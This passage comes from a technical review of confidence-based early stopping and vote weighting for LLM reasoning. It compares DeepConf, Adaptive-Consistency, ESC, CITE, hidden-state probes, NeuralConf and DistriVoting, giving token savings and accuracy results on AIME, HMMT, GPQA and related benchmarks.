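The online version of DeepConf saves computation by stopping low-confidence traces while the model is still writing them, and by ending sampling once the answers agree. Filtering finished traces saves none, because the model has already written them. Fu and colleagues report that the online version used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 traces. Much of the saving comes from the agreement rule, which other researchers had already used and which doesn't need a confidence score.

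### The algorithm

For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up traces. Each gets its lowest-window score, the smallest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens.
2. These scores determine a threshold s. In the 10% setting (DeepConf-low), s is their 90th percentile, so roughly the best tenth of traces clear it. In the 90% setting (DeepConf-high), s is their 10th percentile.
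3. The model starts another trace. After each token, the program updates the average confidence of the latest window, and it ends the trace as soon as that average drops below s.
4. After each trace, the program computes the leading answer's share of the total vote weight. Sampling ends when this share reaches 95% or when the budget, usually 512 traces, runs out.

The lowest-window score suits early stopping because it can never rise as a trace grows. Once a trace's score drops below the threshold s, it stays below, so a filter with the same threshold would have discarded the trace anyway. The mean and tail scores can rise again, and the tail score can't be computed until the trace ends.

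A stopped trace has usually not reached an answer, so it adds no vote. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses its own version of the procedure, which explicitly discards stopped traces and lets the number of completed traces vary.

Sixteen warm-up traces give only a rough threshold s. Ten percent of 16 is 1.6, so roughly the best two traces determine s. If s equals the second-highest score, the share of later traces that clear it lies between about 3% and 22% in four cases out of five, so the share for any one question can be far from the nominal 10%. Averaged over many runs, this did little harm. In 15 model–dataset pairs, online accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the same filter applied to 512 finished traces.

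### Following one question

Suppose a model's traces average 13,000 tokens, as Qwen3-32B's do on AIME 2024. Of the 16 warm-up traces, 15 end with the answer 204 and one with 210. In the 10% setting, the confidence threshold is 15.2.

The next trace's window average starts above 15.2 but drops to 15.1 after 8,500 tokens, so the program stops it. The program stops most later traces for the same reason. About one in ten of them stays above 15.2 throughout and finishes, and its answer is counted in the vote.

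After the warm-up, 204 has 15 of 16 votes, or 93.75% (ignoring small differences in weight). Four more votes for 204 bring it to 19 of 20, or 95%, and sampling ends. The 10% setting takes about 40 more attempts to get those four votes and uses around 570,000 tokens in total for the question. The 90% setting takes four or five attempts and uses about 265,000 tokens in total. A plain vote over 512 traces would use 6.7 million.

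On an easy question, the lenient setting can use fewer tokens than the strict one. The strict setting saves more tokens when the answers never reach 95% agreement and the model has to start all 512 traces.

This example counts all 16 warm-up traces towards agreement. The paper's description is ambiguous, but its token counts support this reading. With a budget of 32 traces, lowering the required share from 95% to 85% saved noticeably more tokens in the 10% setting. That could hardly happen if only the few traces above the threshold counted, because one dissenting vote among so few would lower the share from 100% to about 80% or less.

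### Token savings and accuracy

Fu and colleagues ran the online tests on their existing pools of finished traces, counting a stopped trace's tokens only up to the point where the rule would have ended it. The table shows results for the 10% setting with a budget of 512 traces. Each cell gives the share of tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a majority vote over 512 traces.

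| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 78%, +5.8 | 69%, +4.1 | 70%, 0.0 | 64%, +7.8 | 65%, −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61%, +6.5 | 53%, −4.4 | 55%, +1.7 | 46%, +2.7 | 56%, +1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67%, +4.7 | 53%, +0.1 | 56%, −0.9 | 44%, +1.1 | 57%, +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80%, −1.0 | 81%, +0.7 | 74%, +0.7 | 73%, −0.5 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80%, +0.3 | 85%, +0.8 | 73%, −0.4 | 76%, −0.8 | not tested |

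The largest token saving was 84.7%, for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, where the total for 30 problems fell from 323 million tokens to 49 million. Accuracy in that run was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the majority vote. The paper's abstract reports the 84.7% saving alongside 99.9% accuracy, but that accuracy comes from applying the tail filter to finished traces.

Accuracy fell in seven of the 23 pairs. Most of these losses were below one point, but Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 dropped from 82.5% to 78.1%. The lowest-window filter did about as badly there on finished traces, so the drop comes from the score rather than from stopping early. For eight of the 20 mathematics pairs in the 10% setting, the paper also found no budget between 32 and 512 at which DeepConf matched the majority vote's accuracy with fewer tokens.

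The 90% setting saved 17% to 59% of tokens, 38% on average. Its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the majority vote to 1.6 points above it.

Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here. Majority voting with GPT-OSS-120B scores 83.8% on BRUMO 2025 in the online results and 86.7% in the offline results. This 2.9-point gap is too large to come from redrawing traces from the same pool, and it exceeds most of the changes in the table.

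### Separating the two savings

For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, Fu and colleagues also ran the confidence threshold without the agreement rule:

| Rule | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 512 traces | 200 | 84.8% |
| 90% setting, confidence stopping only | 194 | 86.4% |
| 90% setting, with agreement rule | 88 | 86.4% |
| 10% setting, confidence stopping only | 140 | 89.5% |
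| 10% setting, with agreement rule | 66 | 89.5% |

In the 90% setting, confidence stopping saves 3% of the tokens, and adding the agreement rule raises the saving to 56%. No run uses the agreement rule alone, but this setting comes close, and it suggests that agreement alone would reduce the total to roughly 90 million tokens. Moving to the strict threshold then saves another 22 million. Confidence is useful mainly for the higher accuracy, and AIME 2024 is the test set where confidence scores have done best.

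Confidence stopping alone saves only 30% of tokens in the strict setting, even though it ends about nine in ten of the later traces. The token counts imply that the stopped traces had already reached about two thirds of the average length. Stopping a trace saves few tokens if the error shows up late.

Confidence stopping accounts for a larger share of the token savings with DeepSeek-8B than with the Qwen3 models, because DeepSeek-8B's weak traces fall below the threshold much earlier. Averaged over the five test sets in the 10% setting, confidence stopping alone saved 55% of tokens for DeepSeek-8B, 36% for Qwen3-8B and 29% for Qwen3-32B. Adding the agreement rule raised these savings to 69%, 54% and 55%.

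The required share of 95% is also fairly cautious. In the 90% setting on AIME 2024, lowering the required share to 85% increased the agreement rule's saving from 55% to 69% with no change in accuracy. With a budget of 32 traces, the 95% rule saved only 22%, because the 16 warm-up traces always run to the end.

Stopping once traces agree saves so much because a reasoning model's traces often reach the same answer. In *DeepPrune*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces per problem from four reasoning models and found that over 80% of trace pairs had matching answers. They criticize confidence stopping for leaving this redundancy and for risking the loss of correct traces. They instead train a judge to compare unfinished traces and predict which ones will agree. Their method used 66% to 88% fewer tokens than a 512-trace vote, with accuracy within 3.4 points of the vote's.

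### Stopping on agreement alone

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every trace whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. If the two most frequent answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the rule computes

$$P=\frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}$$

and stops when P exceeds 0.95. Here q is the leader's true share among traces that give one of these two answers, and the formula treats all values of q as equally likely beforehand. Four matching answers in a row give P = 0.97, so sampling ends there. With one dissenting vote, the leader needs six.

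On 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three models, Adaptive-Consistency needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed-size vote and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 10 samples instead of 40. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers vary more, needed about 22.

Adaptive-Consistency and DeepConf both use a 95% threshold, but Adaptive-Consistency applies it to the probability that the leading answer will stay ahead, while DeepConf applies it to that answer's share of the vote. After 100 traces that split 60–40, the probability is about 98%, so Adaptive-Consistency would have stopped. DeepConf would continue to the end of its budget because the leader's share is only 60%.

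*Escape Sky-high Cost* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an even simpler method, Early-Stopping Self-Consistency (ESC). The model samples traces in small windows of five or eight and stops when all the answers in one window match. Any answer other than the model's most common one has a probability of at most one half on each trace, so the probability that it fills a given window of eight is at most 1 in 256.

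With GPT-4, ESC cut the average number of samples from 40 to 8 on GSM8K (an 80.1% saving) and from 64 to 42 on the harder MATH set (33.8%), with the same accuracy. With the small Llama-2 7B, ESC saved 22% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH because the model's answers seldom agreed.

*EAGer* (2025) compared ESC with online DeepConf on AIME 2025, using a budget of 32 traces:

| Model | Tokens saved, ESC | Tokens saved, DeepConf | Hours, all 32 traces | Hours, ESC | Hours, DeepConf |
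|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0% | 21% | 11 | 60 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 12% | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 41% | 14% | 27 | 40 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30% | 30% | 29 | 30 | 20 |

ESC saved more tokens than DeepConf on two models and the same number on a third, but it always took longer because each window has to finish before the next one starts. The running times are only a rough guide, since they depend heavily on the hardware and software. The budget also puts DeepConf at a disadvantage if half of it goes to a standard warm-up. *EAGer* doesn't compare the accuracy of the resulting votes, so the test only covers token use and running time.

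### Certifying the most common answer

Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, point out that Adaptive-Consistency's 0.95 threshold doesn't necessarily bound the chance of settling on an answer that isn't the model's most common one. The rule checks after every trace, so it has many opportunities to stop when an answer is ahead by chance. If two answers are almost equally common and the budget is unlimited, the rule will eventually stop, and nearly half the time it will choose the less common answer.

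Stopping rules that guarantee a limit on error need more evidence. PPR-1v1, described by Qiu and colleagues, requires eight matching answers to limit error to 5% when there are two possible answers, and 19 when there are 1,000, as on AIME.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, published a procedure in May 2026 that doesn't need to know how many answers are possible. Someone first names a target answer r, and the procedure then tests whether r is more common than every other answer. For a rival answer a, it runs an imaginary series of bets that starts with a capital of 1. The capital grows by a factor of 1 + λ whenever a trace answers r, shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ whenever one answers a, and otherwise stays the same:

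$$E_t=(1+\lambda)^{N_t(r)}\,(1-\lambda)^{N_t(a)}$$

$N_t(r)$ and $N_t(a)$ are the vote counts after t traces, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1. If a is at least as common as r, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With λ = 0.5, the capital passes 60 when r leads a by 12 votes to 1. The full procedure averages over several values of λ. This limit holds no matter how often someone checks, so stopping early doesn't weaken it.

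A common answer may also not have appeared yet, so CITE requires a lower bound on the probability of r to exceed an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. After nine traces, that upper bound is about 42%. Each of the three parts can fail with a probability of at most 1 in 60, so the probability that any of them fails is at most 5%.

The number of traces needed depends mostly on how far ahead r is. Ota and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on AIME 2026, using the model's most common answer as the target. Problems on which every trace gave the same answer needed nine traces. A lead of 43 percentage points required 34 on average, and a lead of 15 points required 360. With a lead of 2.4 points, CITE reached a certificate in only 4% of runs, even with 1,024 traces.

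*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that an earlier procedure, MMC, certifies an absolute majority. This is a stronger condition than CITE's, and it can fail when the other votes scatter. On the problem with the 43-point lead, where the model gave more than 100 different answers, MMC succeeded in about 2% of runs and CITE in all of them.

W-CITE is a weighted form of CITE in which each trace has a confidence weight between 0 and 1 and moves the capital in proportion to that weight. It certifies the answer that a confidence-weighted vote would choose with unlimited traces. Weighting reduces the number of traces needed if it widens the leader's margin. On the problem with the 15-point lead, W-CITE needed 275 traces, compared with 360 for CITE. On unanimous problems it needed one or two more traces than CITE, because a weight below 1 makes each vote count for less.

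Both certificates concern which answer the model gives most often, not whether that answer is correct. In this experiment, the prompt told the model to solve each problem in under 100 tokens, which encourages guessing, and its most common answer was wrong on six of the 30 problems. The correct answer to problem 30 is 393, but the model consistently answered 243. CITE certified 243 in every run after nine traces, and W-CITE certified it after 11. The certificate was valid each time because 243 was the model's most common answer.

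## Hidden-state probes and learned readings of the confidence sequence

The trace scores described so far come from fixed formulas, which need graded answers only to tune a setting such as a temperature. A learned score is the output of a small classifier trained on graded traces to tell correct ones from wrong ones, and then applied to new questions. A probe takes the model's hidden states as input, while other classifiers take only the sequence of token confidences that DeepConf averages. Both kinds can separate correct from wrong traces well when traces from all questions are pooled, but the gains in voted accuracy are usually much smaller.

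### Training a probe on graded traces

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses a simple recipe. Qwen3-14B answers about 10,000 trivia questions from the training part of TriviaQA, and a second model grades the answers. For each trace, a program saves the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, a vector h of 5,120 numbers. It then fits a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

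Here w is a list of 5,120 weights and b is a constant. Fitting chooses them so that p is high for correct traces and low for wrong ones, with a penalty on large weights. The language model doesn't change. It has 40 layers, each with its own hidden states, and the probe did best on separate validation questions when it used layer 24. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network did not consistently improve the results.

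A probe must be tested on questions that were not in its training data. Traces for the same question resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the others by identifying the question and predicting from how often the model got it right. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) therefore keeps all 128 traces for a question in the same split, with 600 questions for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing.

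Grading by final answer is cheap but crude. A trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

### Turning the probability into a vote weight

The simplest rule multiplies each vote by p. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) used this rule with a trained verifier that reads the text of a trace instead of the hidden states. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, raise the probability to a power first:

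$$\mathrm{Score}(a)=\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]\;p_i^{\tau}$$

With τ = 0, this is a majority vote. Larger values of τ increase the differences between the traces' weights, much as a low temperature does in CISC. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give a weight ratio of 1.5 at τ = 1 and about 3.4 at τ = 3.

A logistic probe also produces the log-odds that a trace is right, which equal w·h + b. Log-odds are the recommended weights in jury theory for questions with two possible answers, but they could fail badly on a hard open-ended question. If the probe gave every trace a 0.2 probability of being right, every weight would be negative, and the answer with the fewest votes would win.

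### A step-level probe on two small models

Yang and colleagues start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a list of features, only some of which are active at a time. Their network takes as input one reasoning step and everything before it. A decoder then rebuilds the step from the features and the same context. Because the decoder already has the context, the features mostly hold what the step adds.

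A three-layer classifier predicts from these features whether the step is correct. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, a program checked the numbers in each step, so the labels describe steps rather than final answers. The classifier judged 78.6% of steps correctly with features from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 80.6% with features from Llama-3.2-1B. Always guessing the more common label would have been correct 70.5% of the time.

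With 16 samples per question, the probe-weighted vote beat the majority vote in all six comparisons. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Test set | Single trace | Majority vote | Probe-weighted vote | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 30.4 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SVAMP | 19.3 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MultiArith | 35.6 | 59.4 | 61.7 | 4 |
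| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 12.0 | 16.6 | 19.4 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SVAMP | 32.3 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MultiArith | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 2 |

The last column assumes test sets of 500, 300 and 180 questions, which fit the published percentages exactly. The average gain is about two points. Yang and colleagues don't report how they chose τ. If they picked the best value on the test questions, their method could not do worse than majority voting, because τ = 0 is the majority vote.

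These models are very small and have a lot of room to improve. Yang and colleagues also used the features from Qwen2.5-0.5B to score traces by two larger models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the weighted vote solved one more problem on AIME 2024 (27 instead of 26 out of 30) and made no difference on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gained three questions on MATH-500 and none on either AIME. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small model's limited capacity and to unfamiliar problems. Because the small model reads text that a larger model wrote, the results provide little evidence about what a probe could find in the larger model's own hidden states.

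### Why a high AUROC changes few votes

The trivia probe shows that a probe with an excellent AUROC can have almost no effect on which answer wins. The table gives its results for Qwen3-14B on four sets of short factual questions. The AUROCs use 10 traces per question, and the percent accuracies use 32.

| Test set | Probe AUROC, all traces pooled | Probe AUROC within questions | Answer frequency AUROC within questions | Majority vote | Highest probe score | Oracle |
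|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |

The probe's AUROC within questions, which matters for voting, is much lower than its pooled AUROC. In a rank vote with an exponent of 1 and two possible answers, the correct answer would need about 31% of the traces to win if the pooled value of 0.948 held within a question. It needs about 38% at a within-question AUROC of 0.743, and about 46% at 0.587, the NQ-open value.

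Also, the ranking could matter for only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions, because only those had both correct and wrong answers among their 10 traces. The pooled AUROC includes the traces from the other 734 as well.

The probe may also partly repeat information already in the vote. The share of traces that give an answer can also be used to score each trace, and its within-question AUROC is close to the probe's. If the probe gives high scores mainly to common answers, weighting by it increases the leader's margin without changing the winner. The study doesn't measure how much the two scores overlap, but overlap would help explain why an AUROC of 0.743 improves the vote so little.

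Taking the answer from the single trace with the highest probe score is about as accurate as majority voting. For Qwen3-14B and a second model, Ministral-3-8B, this method's accuracy on the four sets ranged from 3.4 points below the majority vote to 0.9 above, and averaged half a point below. Kang and colleagues lost almost seven points on MATH when they chose the trace with the highest self-certainty instead, although their tasks and models were different.

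The study weights votes by the confidence a model states, not directly by the probe's output. To train that model, the probe scores sampled traces, a program replaces the confidence stated in each trace with that score, and a base model learns from the edited traces to state similar numbers. This weighting produced the half-point gain on TriviaQA described earlier. The gain's 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 1.0 points, so the true gain could be zero.

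The fine-tuned model also tends to give high confidence to several incompatible answers. Its average confidences for mutually exclusive answers to the same question added up to 1.38, but the total should be at most 1 because no more than one of those answers can be right. The original model's total was 2.29, so the training helped, but the weights still favor the right answer less than they should.

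The probe's output does not reveal some errors. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-14B answered multiple-choice MMLU questions with the options in four different orders. When it gave the same wrong answer in every order, a probe trained on such questions still assigned that answer an average probability of 0.67 of being right. Majority voting fails most reliably on this kind of question.

### Hidden-state verifiers on AIME and GPQA

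Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, compare each trace with the average successful and the average failed trace. For every layer l, they subtract the hidden state at the start of the reasoning from the one at the end. The difference $\Delta h_l$ is meant to capture what the reasoning changed and leave out the effect of the question. They average these differences over 10,000 correct traces to get a reference point $v_l$ for each layer, and do the same for 10,000 wrong ones. To rank new traces, they use the distance to the successful average:

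$$d = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert \Delta h_l - v_l\rVert$$

A smaller distance means a better trace. The method has no weights to train, but it still needs graded traces, which come from older AIME problems and the harder levels of MATH.

Liang and colleagues' best-known result uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. A majority vote over 64 traces solved 17 problems (56.7%), and a vote among the 16 traces closest to the successful average solved 21 (70.0%). They highlighted this result from experiments with three models, three test sets and three filter sizes, so it probably overstates the typical gain. They also report that filtering improved the vote on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

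The method's advantage over giving every trace the same label depends heavily on the model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it labelled 80.9% of AIME 2024 traces correctly, while labelling every trace "wrong" would have been correct about 55% of the time. For Polaris-4B, a stronger model, it labelled 81.1% correctly. But the published error rates suggest that about 78% of that model's traces were right, so labelling every trace "right" would have done almost as well. The method caught only about half of Polaris-4B's wrong traces.

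Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, read more of the model's internal state. Their verifier inserts a special token at any point in a trace, and a small trained add-on then reads the values that the model has stored for all earlier tokens. To train it on unfinished traces, they give the token at position t of a trace with T tokens the target

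$$c_t = 0.5+(y-0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through a correct trace, the target is 0.75. The rule is only a rough guess about where a trace went wrong, since a trace that fails in its last step gets falling targets from the beginning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, Zhuang and colleagues report that their scores consistently did better than those of earlier verifiers and substantially narrowed the gap to the oracle. Their tests included weighted votes.

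Hidden states have uses besides voting. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used a probe to end a trace early and save tokens. *HSRM* (2026) used a 2-million-parameter network, which takes hidden states as input, to pick one solution to each mathematics problem. It matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-only verifier in 15 of 16 settings, which suggests that hidden states contain information about correctness that is hard to get from the text.

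### NeuralConf and the shape of the confidence sequence

DeepConf reduces thousands of token confidences to one average, and a researcher has to decide in advance which part of the trace to average. Liu and colleagues instead train a classifier, NeuralConf, that learns which patterns in the confidences to use. Its only input is the last 2,048 token confidences of a trace, computed with DeepConf's formula, so it has no access to the question, the text, the hidden states or the answer.

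NeuralConf is a small one-dimensional convolutional network. It slides learned filters along a trace's confidence sequence, so it can respond to a pattern such as a sudden drop wherever it occurs. A final layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, and each trace's vote counts in proportion to its score.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Liu and colleagues plot AUROC over individual test traces rather than within questions. NeuralConf had a higher AUROC than DeepConf's tail score at every input length from 4 to 2,048 values, and its AUROC generally rose as the network received more of the sequence. With a fixed window of 64 tokens, AUROC was generally higher near the end of a trace, which is consistent with the poor results of DeepConf's filter on the first 10% of tokens.

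Voted accuracy changed much less. These results are percentages, based on 128 traces per question and 300 test questions per set. The MMLU questions come from nine science, mathematics and computing subjects.

| Rule | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Tail score, top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Tail score, top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Bottom-10% score, top 10% | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
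| NeuralConf, all traces weighted | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

NeuralConf gained about two questions on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. DeepConf's tail score with a 90% filter, which needs no training, gained one on GSM8K, none on MATH and one on MMLU. Liu and colleagues trained NeuralConf five times with different random seeds and found that its accuracy varied by 0.3 points or less. But all five versions used the same traces for the same 300 questions, so this spread doesn't include variation from the choice of questions.

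Keeping only the top 10% of traces substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, with 21 fewer questions answered correctly using the tail score and 25 fewer using the bottom-10% score. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of votes left, about 13 per question compared with 51 in DeepConf's own experiments. A score that poorly separates correct from incorrect traces within a question would have the same effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

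Liu and colleagues also tested NeuralConf on ReClor, a multiple-choice reasoning test with plausible wrong options. The AUROC was only modestly above chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and much higher with a 7-billion-parameter model. They report no voted accuracy for ReClor, so it's unclear whether the higher AUROC would make voting more accurate.

### Distribution-guided voting

*Believe Your Model* fits a filter to the confidence scores of each question separately, without any graded traces. The method, DistriVoting, assumes that the scores for a question are a mixture of two bell curves:

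$$p(x)=\pi_1\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\pi_2\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$$

Here x is a trace's confidence score, and π, μ and σ are the share, centre and width of each curve. The method treats the fitted curve with the higher centre as representing the correct traces, and keeps the traces that belong to it. If the two curves have the same share and width, and their centres are 17 and 14, the cutoff is 15.5. The cutoff depends on how each question's scores are distributed.

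DistriVoting then picks a likely wrong answer from the discarded traces. It removes every kept trace that gives this answer, unless the answer is also the leading one among the kept traces. It then divides the remaining traces into confidence bands, holds a weighted vote in each band, and combines the winners in a final weighted vote.

With 128 traces per question, the accuracies in percent were:

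| Model | Rule | HMMT 2025 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | Majority vote | 69.1 | 86.7 | 80.4 | 93.1 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | DistriVoting | 82.6 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Majority vote | 62.1 | 86.5 | 77.0 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DistriVoting | 64.4 | 89.0 | 78.7 | 93.2 | 72.7 |

For DeepSeek-8B, all five gains are within one point of the gains Fu and colleagues got by keeping the top 10% of traces by tail score, so fitting the cutoff to each question seems to add little for this model. It may matter more for Qwen3-32B. The fixed 10% filter lowered that model's accuracy on HMMT and BRUMO, while DistriVoting gained 2.4 points on HMMT and lost only 0.1 on BRUMO. This comparison is rough because the two papers use different traces and vote sizes.

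The paper compares against a filter that keeps the top half of traces, which is a lenient setting for DeepSeek-8B. This choice reflects the difficulty of finding one retention rate that suits every test set. For Qwen3-8B, the best rates on the five test sets were 6%, 9%, 36%, 42% and 96%.

Most of the gain comes from the bell-curve filter. When followed by an ordinary weighted vote, it accounts for 3.5 of the 3.9 points that DeepSeek-8B gains on average, and for 1.9 of Qwen3-32B's 2.1. With only 8 traces per question, the filter did no better than keeping the top half, probably because eight scores are too few to fit two curves. The method also prompts the model to reflect whenever its confidence drops. This raises accuracy further, but it changes the traces, so it isn't a test of voting.

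The filter looks poor as a classifier. For DeepSeek-8B, it classified traces as correct or incorrect with 60.5% accuracy, while labeling every trace correct would have been about 69% accurate. On an easy question where every trace is correct, the filter still labels some of them incorrect, which lowers its accuracy but can't change the vote. It helps when it removes more incorrect traces than correct ones on a closely contested question.

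Filtering also improves the pool of traces more than it improves the vote. On GPQA-Diamond, it raised the share of correct traces from 64.5% to 75.9%, but voted accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Much of the improvement in the pool must therefore come from questions where the winning answer stayed the same. Among the traces that pass the bell-curve filter, the confidence score has an AUROC of only 0.583, so it provides little information for further weighting.

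### The cost of graded traces and transfer to new subjects

NeuralConf used 900 questions with 128 traces each for training and validation, or about 115,000 graded traces per benchmark. CLUE used 20,000 traces for each model, chosen from a larger pool with 32 attempts per problem. If these traces averaged 13,000 tokens, generating just those 20,000 would take 260 million tokens, about as many as running a 512-trace vote on each of 39 questions. That is reasonable for someone who expects to run thousands of large votes, but someone with one difficult exam to answer would do better to use the tokens for more traces on the exam itself.

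The answers also have to be gradable. A program can check most mathematics answers, but the trivia study needed a second language model as grader. A human audit of 200 graded answers found one error. A new model needs a new probe because its hidden states have a different layout. The best layer and the best readings within that layer differed between Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

Liu and colleagues compare NeuralConf, trained on 600 graded questions from each benchmark, with DeepConf filters at their recommended settings. A fairer comparison would use the same questions to choose the score and retention rate for the simpler DeepConf filter.

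The scores work better on some new subjects than on others. The trivia probe's within-question AUROC fell from 0.743 on TriviaQA to 0.561 on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions that is much harder for the model. On MATH-500, the same probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.864 without any mathematics in its training data, compared with 0.638 for the model's stated confidence. The probe's probabilities were much too low there, with an average calibration error of about 40 percentage points on traces that were right 94% of the time. This needn't hurt a vote if the probe ranks each question's traces well, but the study reports no within-question AUROC for mathematics.

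Liu and colleagues train and test NeuralConf on the same benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the patterns it learns on GSM8K would help on MMLU. CLUE is more encouraging because its reference traces all come from mathematics, yet Liang and colleagues still report better votes on GPQA's science questions.

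## Token confidence retested against answers that survive regeneration

Unlike a learned score, DeepConf's scores, self-certainty and P(True) don't require graded traces, so they can be used on a new model immediately. Iwase and colleagues tested them on five reasoning models in May 2026. None of the scores ranked traces well on all five, and for one model the token scores were usually higher for wrong traces than for correct ones.

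The same paper proposes an alternative to measuring confidence. A program cuts off the end of a trace, the model writes a new ending, and the program checks whether the answer stays the same.

### Five models and four test sets

The models are OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, NVIDIA's Nemotron3-30B and Nemotron2-9B, and Mistral's Ministral3-14B. Of these five, DeepConf's experiments included only the two GPT-OSS models. Each model wrote 128 traces per question (64 for Ministral3-14B) on AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025, HMMT 2026 and FrontierScience-Olympiad. The HMMT problems date from February 2026, after all five models were released, so they can't have been in the training data.

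For each vote, a program draws traces from this pool, with repeats allowed, until it reaches a fixed token budget per question. Reading token probabilities uses none of this budget, which favors scores computed from them, such as DeepConf's.

### How well the scores rank traces

The table shows within-question AUROC, averaged here over the four test sets:

| Model | Self-certainty | DeepConf bottom 10% | DeepConf tail | Verbal 0–100 | P(True) |
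|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.606 | 0.563 | 0.651 | 0.502 | 0.549 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.540 | 0.538 | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.521 | 0.502 | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.542 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.607 | 0.567 | 0.672 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.357 | 0.354 | 0.383 | 0.501 | 0.460 |

Most of these values are close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. The tail score did better than self-certainty in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test set, which supports the decision by Fu and colleagues to look at the end of a trace. Their other idea, that a trace's weakest passages reveal its errors, did badly. The bottom-10% score ranked traces worse than self-certainty, which is a simple average over the whole trace, in 16 of the 20 combinations. (Iwase and colleagues used windows of 1,024 tokens for it, half the usual length.)

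The averages combine very different results across test sets. For GPT-OSS-120B, the tail score has an AUROC of 0.728 on HMMT but only 0.565 on the science set, where a single trace is right about a third of the time. Iwase and colleagues conclude that confidence scores fail on difficult problems, where a better vote would be most useful.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. AIME is the easiest of the four sets for Nemotron3-30B, with 90% of single traces correct, yet the model's tail score does worst there, at 0.465. On BRUMO, where 82% of its traces are correct, the same score reaches 0.755. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each mathematics set has only 17 to 26 questions per model that have both correct and wrong traces.

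### Ministral3-14B's reversed confidence

For Ministral3-14B, all three token scores have an AUROC between 0.318 and 0.421 on every test set. Self-certainty has the lowest, 0.318 on the science set, which means that the correct trace scores higher in fewer than a third of correct–wrong pairs. P(True) also tends to be slightly higher for wrong traces, with an AUROC of 0.441 to 0.477, and the verbal rating from 0 to 100 is near chance.

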